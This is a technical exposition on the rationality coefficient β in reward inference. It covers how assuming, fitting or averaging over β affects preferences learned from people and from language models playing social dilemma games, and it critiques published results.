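*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) averages over β once for each data set. Three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played three games against a scripted partner whose rule was stated in the prompt. Over one to five rounds, a model received ten tokens per round and chose a number from 0 to 10.

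In the public goods game, the number is a contribution that costs the contributor money but benefits the partner. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some of their tokens if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. All three games also have environmental consequences, which are reported separately and never paid out.

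If X is the model's own earnings, Y the partner's and E the environmental outcome, the utility is

U = (1/10) × {θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E}.

The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env stand for money, equality and the environment, and θ_a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. A negative θ_eq describes a taste for inequality. The scale of the weights is fixed by requiring θ_m, the absolute value of θ_eq, and θ_env to sum to one. Dividing amounts of money by ten makes the ten-token allowance the unit of money. How consistently a model chooses between amounts of money then depends on βθ_m/10, where β is what Abels and colleagues call decision precision. A model with a smaller θ_m therefore needs a higher β to choose as consistently.

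Four other parameters can explain choices that don't maximise utility. They are the discounting of later rounds, the chance of looking only one step ahead, the tendency to repeat the previous action, and the lapse rate, which is how often a person chooses entirely at random.

The prior on the weights is uniform over all combinations that meet the constraint. The prior on β is set through 1/β, which follows the positive half of a normal distribution with a scale of 0.05. This gives β a median of about 30 and a 95% probability of being above 10. At β = 30, the odds are 20 to 1 that a purely selfish person chooses the option with one extra token, so the prior strongly favours consistent choice.

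The sampler is a version of Metropolis–Hastings that draws the weights and the behavioural parameters together, in four chains of up to 50,000 draws each. The sampled weights, taken alone, already follow their marginal posterior, so marginalising takes no further work.

The draws also preserve the trade-offs between explanations. A low contribution may come from little concern for the partner, short-sighted planning or heavy discounting. If several combinations fit, the posterior contains all of them and the intervals for the weights widen. The sampler makes large jumps so that it can move between very different explanations. The researchers ran 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times to measure directly how much a model's choices vary, which helps separate imprecision from lapses. They caution that joint estimation doesn't establish a unique division between preferences and decision-making.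 Some of the dependence between the weights comes from the anchor, since raising one weight leaves less room for the others.

Abels and colleagues gave the language models 23 personas with definite priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and compared the fitted weights with the intended ones. The correlations were 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. For the purely environmental persona, the average fitted environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. A mismatch like this can mean either that the method failed or that the language model didn't follow its instructions. The personas also had no intended β, so the comparison can't show whether β was estimated correctly. Abels and colleagues did not test whether the method recovers known parameters from simulated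 choices.

Prediction on held-out scenarios gives indirect support for the joint model. Abels and colleagues compared it with four constrained models:

- The weights are fixed at the persona's intended values, the agent plans optimally, and β is fixed at 10,000, which makes choices almost deterministic. Nothing is fitted.
- The weights are fixed at the intended values, and all the behavioural parameters are fitted.
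- The weights are fixed at the intended values, the agent plans optimally, and only β is fitted.
- The weights are fitted, but the agent plans optimally and β is fixed at 10,000.

The joint model generally predicted better than the model with nothing fitted, and it beat the other two models with intended weights on all six measures in every game. It was also clearly better in likelihood and accuracy than the model with fitted weights and β fixed at 10,000. That model comes closest to plugging in one value of β, but it also leaves out lapses, discounting and repetition, so β alone may not explain the difference.

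No comparison fixed β at the joint model's own estimate. Each fit pooled about 1,400 games, so the posterior of β was probably narrow, and plugging in its median might have given nearly the same weights as averaging over β. The researchers plugged in posterior medians when they used answers to one-off choice questions to predict behaviour in the final round of the games.

### When one value is good enough

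Plugging in one value works well when separate data have determined β precisely. Suppose the person in the four-choice example had first answered 200 questions in which the two options' rewards were known to differ by one unit, and had picked the better option 150 times. The estimate of β is again 1.10, now with a standard error of 0.16. Plugging it in gives odds of 9 to 1 for reward 1, and averaging over the remaining uncertainty gives 8.5 to 1.

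Plugging in one value also works when the quantity of interest hardly depends on β. For the person with two reward weights and 200 answers, the standard error of the direction of the weights is 6.4 degrees, compared with 6.3 degrees if β were known. A learner that only needs the direction therefore loses almost nothing by treating the estimate of β as exact.

Plugging in one value of β can understate the uncertainty in the size of the weights. In the payment example, the first kind of discomfort cost the household an estimated $1.38 per unit. Treating the estimated β of 1.10 per dollar as exact gives this cost a standard error of $0.24. Including the uncertainty in β raises the standard error to $0.31.

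With more data, the procedures often agree on which reward to favour before they agree on the odds. If the person picks A in 30 choices out of 40, the odds for reward 1 are 187 to 1 by profile likelihood, about 700 to 1 with an exponential prior of mean 1, and 3.5 billion to 1 with β = 1.10 plugged in. All three favour reward 1 strongly enough for most purposes. But a robot that acts only when the chance of error is below one in a million would act if it used the plug-in odds and wait if it used either of the others.

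Plugging in one value is most dangerous after a short, perfect record. If the person picks A four times out of four, the estimate of β under reward 1 is infinite, and plugging it in rules out reward 2. Profile likelihood gives odds of only 16 to 1 for reward 1, and averaging with the same exponential prior gives 15 to 1. If the person then picked B, a learner using the infinite β would have no reward left that could explain all five choices.

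The extra computation needed for averaging depends on the task. For single choices, averaging over a grid of ten values of β takes ten evaluations of a simple formula. In a sequential task with optimal action values, the values don't depend on β, so the learner solves the task once for each candidate reward and recomputes only the choice probabilities. Soft values depend on β, so the learner must solve the task ten times for each candidate reward. In the earlier task with 1,000 situations, this would take about ten billion multiplications per candidate reward instead of one billion. Profile likelihood requires a similar amount of computation because the learner must search over β for every reward.

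Sampling β together with the reward avoids the grid, but gives the sampler one more unknown. With soft values, the sampler must also solve the task again whenever it proposes a new β. Games between several agents take more computation, since each solution is an equilibrium. On the random three-player games, the direct method of Villin and Dimitrakakis took 6,200 seconds and the best policy-based version took 384. Plugging in one β would not have saved most of the direct method's time, because the method would still have had to compute a new equilibrium for every candidate reward.

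## What does a wrong coefficient do to the learned reward?

With unlimited data and a reward that can take any size, assuming the wrong β only rescales the learned reward, and the learner still makes the right decisions. In experiments, however, a wrong β can do serious harm, especially if it is too high. These experiments fix the size of the reward or use a prior that favours certain sizes, so the reward can't freely rescale to make up for the error. The learner also gets few answers, and β then determines how strongly each mistake counts.

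### When the reward cannot change size

The person in the running example has weights θ = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 2.5, and picks the better option 81.8% of the time in one kind of question and 88.1% in the other. Suppose a learner has unlimited answers to both kinds. The table shows its maximum-likelihood weights at several assumed values of β.

| Assumed β | Weights of any size | Weights of length one | Feature 2 relative to feature 1, at length one |
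|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 2) | (0.64, 0.77) | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.3 |
| 5 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.36, 0.93) | 2.6 |
| 10 | (0.15, 0.2) | (0.16, 0.99) | 6.0 |

If the weights can take any size, the learner gives feature 2 a third more weight than feature 1, whatever β it assumes. If the weight vector must have length one, a learner that assumes β = 10 gives feature 2 six times the weight of feature 1. With β = 10, a weight of 0.6 on feature 1 predicts one mistake in about 400 questions, but the person makes one in five or six. Only a much smaller weight can explain so many mistakes. The learner can't shrink both weights, so it shrinks the first, where mistakes are more common, and leaves the mistakes about feature 2 unexplained. Underestimating β distorts the ratio of the weights much less here, lowering it only from 1.33 to 1.2 as the assumed β approaches zero.

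The size of the distortion depends on the questions. If the differences between options pointed equally often in every direction, any positive β would give the right direction for the reward weights with unlimited data, because the mix of easy and hard questions would be the same for all weight vectors of length one.

A prior on the weights limits their size less strictly, and its effect fades as data accumulate. Suppose the learner assumes β = 0.25 and gives the first weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight of about 6 would explain why the person picks the better option 82% of the time. After 100 answers, the most probable weight is only 3.2 because the prior makes large weights implausible, but after 10,000 answers it is about 6.

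With few answers, a high β also makes the learner far too confident, as in the earlier example where four mixed choices gave odds of 22,000 to 1.

### Fitted, default and true values

Ghosal and colleagues measured how much a wrong coefficient harms the learned reward in small grid worlds. Each grid had 100 tiles and a goal in one corner, and the learner considered 1,000 unit-length reward functions over the four tile colours. A simulated person gave feedback as demonstrations, comparisons of two paths, or stop commands, which cut a planned path short at the best moment.

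The simulated person first gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, and the learner found the β that made all 20 most probable. The person then gave five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward function, and the learner updated its probabilities for the 1,000 candidates separately using the fitted β, a default β of 1 and the true β. The researchers scored each version by having a robot pursue the average of the candidates, weighted by posterior probability, and measuring its normalised regret. This is 0 if the robot does as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than acting at random.

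The fitted β gave almost the same regret as the true one for all three kinds of feedback. The default β of 1 gave much higher regret when the person was very noisy and 1 was too high, but about the same regret as the others when 1 was too low. The fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average, but the paper doesn't report which true values this average covers, and an error of that size is large if β is 0.1 but negligible if β is 10.

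These results show the benefit of knowing β, but not that a learner can estimate it jointly with an unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to put a calibration reward "into a human's head". They suggest that one could instead fit β to feedback on an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards, but they did not try this.

### Why underestimation did little harm

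The robot acted on an average reward, and this helps to explain why a low β was so harmless. Let d be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. For a small β, the probability of an answer is approximately

1/2 + βθ·d/4.

If all directions of θ are equally probable beforehand and β is small enough, the posterior average of θ points in the same direction as the sum of all the d's, so the learner is in effect counting votes. In the running example, the net votes are 82 − 18 = 64 for feature 1 and 88 − 12 = 76 for feature 2, so the learner estimates that feature 2 matters 1.19 times as much as feature 1, while the true ratio is 1.33. Making β even smaller shortens the average vector but doesn't change its direction, so a robot pursuing the learned reward behaves the same way.

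Underestimating β did make the results worse by another measure. When Ghosal and colleagues compared the learned reward values with the true ones, the default β gave a larger squared error than the fitted β, even where its regret was no worse. They suggest that the learned reward may have differed from the true one by a constant, which can leave behaviour unchanged. Another likely cause is the shortening of the average, since a vector of half the proper length has a squared error of 0.25 even if it points in exactly the right direction.

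Jeon and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry in a different setting. In their simulation, a person could correct a robot's path or switch the robot off, and a separate coefficient described how well the person chose between the two. The largest errors came from assuming that this choice was deliberate when it was random. For people with coefficients of 2.5, 5 or 7.5, assuming the wrong value barely changed the robot's conclusions. Even assuming the true value did not always give the lowest expected regret.

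### A proof that leaves out a sum

Ghosal and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for assuming a low β. Their first proposition is that if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. If this were right, assuming a low β would do no harm when the demonstrator is perfect.

Suppose option A is worth 0.8 and option B is worth 0.6, so the person picks A. The learner considers only reward vectors of length one.

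| Candidate rewards for A and B | Probability of choosing A if β = 1 | If β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 (true) | 55% | 73% |
| 1 and 0 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0.71 and −0.71 | 80% | 99.9% |

The third candidate makes the choice most probable at every positive β, because it has the widest gap between the options. The first error in the proof is the inference that no other candidate gives A a higher reward because A has the highest true reward of the available options. The second candidate does give A a higher reward. The second error is using exp(β × A's reward) as the likelihood, which leaves out the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and that sum also depends on the candidate. The proposition would fail even without the length constraint, since doubling the true rewards would make the choice of A more probable.

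All three candidates rank A above B, so a robot acting on the wrong one would still choose correctly here. But it might choose wrongly elsewhere, for example between A and a third option worth 0.75.

Contrary to their second proposition, the learner does not always become more confident as the assumed β rises, though it often does. Suppose the chosen option's reward exceeds the alternative's by 1 under one candidate reward function and by 0.1 under another. The odds between the candidates are even at β = 0, rise to 1.6 to 1 at β = 5 and return to even as β grows without limit, because both candidates then predict the choice with certainty. Their third result is a stronger reason to assume a low β, because it shows that after the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

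### What changes with more demonstrations

Bajgar and colleagues tested wrong values of β in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose method approximates the posterior over action values and rewards. They picked four values of β that produced distinct behaviour in grid worlds, from random to optimal. They generated demonstrations with each value and ran the learner on them with each of the four values, giving 16 combinations. They repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds and gave the learner 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations.

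With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the demonstrator's true one. With more data, its results depended more on how closely the assumed β matched the true one. Bajgar and colleagues still conclude that slightly underestimating β seems better than overestimating it.

One would expect this pattern from a learner with a prior on the reward. When there are few demonstrations, a low β gives them less weight relative to the prior, which keeps the learner from treating chance actions as evidence of strong preferences. As demonstrations accumulate, chance actions average out, so discounting them helps less.

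However, the study's measure doesn't isolate errors in the reward. It compares how much probability the demonstrator and the learner give to the best action. The learner's probability depends on both the assumed β and the learned action values, so errors in the two could cancel and the learner would still match the demonstrator. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel in the reported averages. The learner always received β as a fixed number, so the study did not test joint estimation.

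### When the person is biased

A person can make many mistakes without being noisy. Suppose someone always chooses the option that is better today, and they answer 100 questions in which the two options differ by one unit of total reward. In 80 of them, the option that is better today is also better overall. The person gets those 80 right, so a learner given the true reward estimates β as ln 4, or about 1.39. This person would give the same answer every time a question was repeated, but if their mistakes were Boltzmann noise, they would do so only 68% of the time.

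The estimated β here measures how often short-sightedness leads to a wrong answer in these questions. With 40 tempting questions out of 100, the same person would get a β of 0.41, and with none they would get an infinite β. A low estimate depends on the choice of questions and may also reflect an awkward interface or a feature missing from the model, so it is not a measure of carelessness.

Lowering β can still help, because it makes the misleading answers count for less. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases in people who otherwise chose with β = 1:

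- Myopia: the person discounts later rewards too heavily.
- Extremal bias: the person judges a path mainly by its best moment instead of its total reward.
- Optimism or pessimism: the person overestimates the chance of good results or of bad ones.

The learner assumed an unbiased person in every case. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias, though a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better. When a person had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model. With myopic demonstrators, a default of 0.5 came closer than a default of 1 to matching the fitted β, and a default of 5 did even worse than 1. Fitting β also helped with myopic comparisons, though over a narrower range of discount factors, but it made little difference for myopic stop commands.

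Fitting β did not help with optimism. To find out why, the researchers calculated which β would best fit each bias with unlimited data. For myopia, the best β was nearly the same across reward functions, so a value fitted on calibration rewards also suited the unknown reward. For optimism, the best β varied more, so a value fitted on one reward could be wrong for another. At the most extreme levels of optimism and pessimism, no combination of a reward function and a β fitted the behaviour well.

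A good fit is not enough to recover the reward. The Boltzmann model could closely reproduce the behaviour of simulated people with a discount factor of 0.1, who hardly looked ahead. But it could do so about equally well with every candidate reward, so their behaviour gave little evidence about which was right.

The harm can be worse when β is fixed at a high value instead of estimated. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases, while the learner assumed a Boltzmann model with β = 10. The learner could end up worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid world, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward and never considers one further away. The learner infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. Modelling the right kind of bias usually helped a great deal, even when the assumed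 strength of the bias was wrong. Because the study kept β at 10, part of the harm may have come from overconfidence, which fitting β would have reduced.

No value of β can guarantee a good result with a myopic person. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong discount factor may infer a reward with the wrong optimal policy, even with unlimited data. More generally, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that one can construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so a slightly wrong model is often good enough.

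Using the same low β for every answer helps least when bias affects most of the answers. Horter and colleagues trained language models on comparisons in which the biased reply won three times out of four. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the models gave the unbiased answer only about 2% of the time on the larger of two test sets. With a separate β for each comparison, based on how biased the preferred reply seemed, they gave it 67.6% of the time. The failure of all four fixed values makes sense if the learned reward can take any size, because the best-fitting reward for a pair of replies with these win rates puts the biased reply ahead by (ln 3)/β, which is 1.1 when β = 1 and 11 when β = 0.1. Lowering β for every answer therefore increases the biased reply's lead.

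### Choosing what to ask

A learner that picks its own questions uses β both to predict which question will be most informative and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues had a learner choose among demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands based on how much it expected each to reduce its uncertainty about the reward.

Even when a person had the same β for all three kinds of question, the best kind depended on β. Demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, while comparisons did better when it was low. A demonstrator chooses among many actions, and a noisy demonstrator will often pick one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison can leave out the uninformative options and offer only two that differ sharply under the candidate rewards.

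The researchers then gave the learner the correct β for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither, and it used a default β otherwise. In one test the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop commands, and the default was 1. Having the right values mattered most for choosing questions, because the default understated how reliable the comparisons were. In another test the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, in the same order, and the default was 10. Demonstrations were usually the best choice anyway, and most of the harm came from trusting the answers too much.

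### A test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, shown one after another. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep going in its last direction if the person pressed no key. People could take as long as they liked over comparisons.

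For each person, the researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth, repeating this with each function held out in turn, for a total of 35 trials. The fitted β led to significantly lower regret than the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a learner that chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

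The evidence is encouraging but limited. The trials were not independent, because each person contributed five and every answer helped fit β in some trials and test the learner in another, so the p-values are probably too small. Participants also pursued rewards displayed on the screen, even in the trials where the learner had to infer them, so the study did not test whether the fitted β carries over to people's own preferences.

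### Is it safer to guess low?

Ghosal and colleagues advise researchers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the side of underestimating it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a different error, a robot's mistaken belief about which options a person had. It finds that some such mistakes do much less harm than others, so a designer may similarly be able to err deliberately towards the safer ones.

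Assuming too low a β slows learning. Suppose a person with β = 2.5 compares two options one unit apart, and the learner is trying to learn which is better. The person picks the better one 92% of the time. On average, each answer raises the log odds of the true reward by 0.85 times the assumed β. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 2 answers if the learner assumes the correct β, 5 if it assumes 1, and 22 if it assumes 0.25.

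Ghosal and colleagues could hardly have detected this drawback in their experiments, because their learner received a fixed number of answers and always acted on its average reward, however unsure it was. A robot that must reach a certain level of confidence before it acts would ask many unnecessary questions. This may be acceptable if a wrong action could injure someone and questions are quick to answer, but not if each answer takes an expert an hour.

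Guessing a low β is also risky when the learner has several advisers. If one adviser has a β of 10 and another a β of 0.1, an answer from the first should count a hundred times as much. A learner that cautiously assumes 0.1 for both will let two answers from the unreliable adviser outweigh one from the reliable adviser.

A learner that averages over the plausible values of β, instead of fixing a low one, can learn faster once the person's answers prove consistent.
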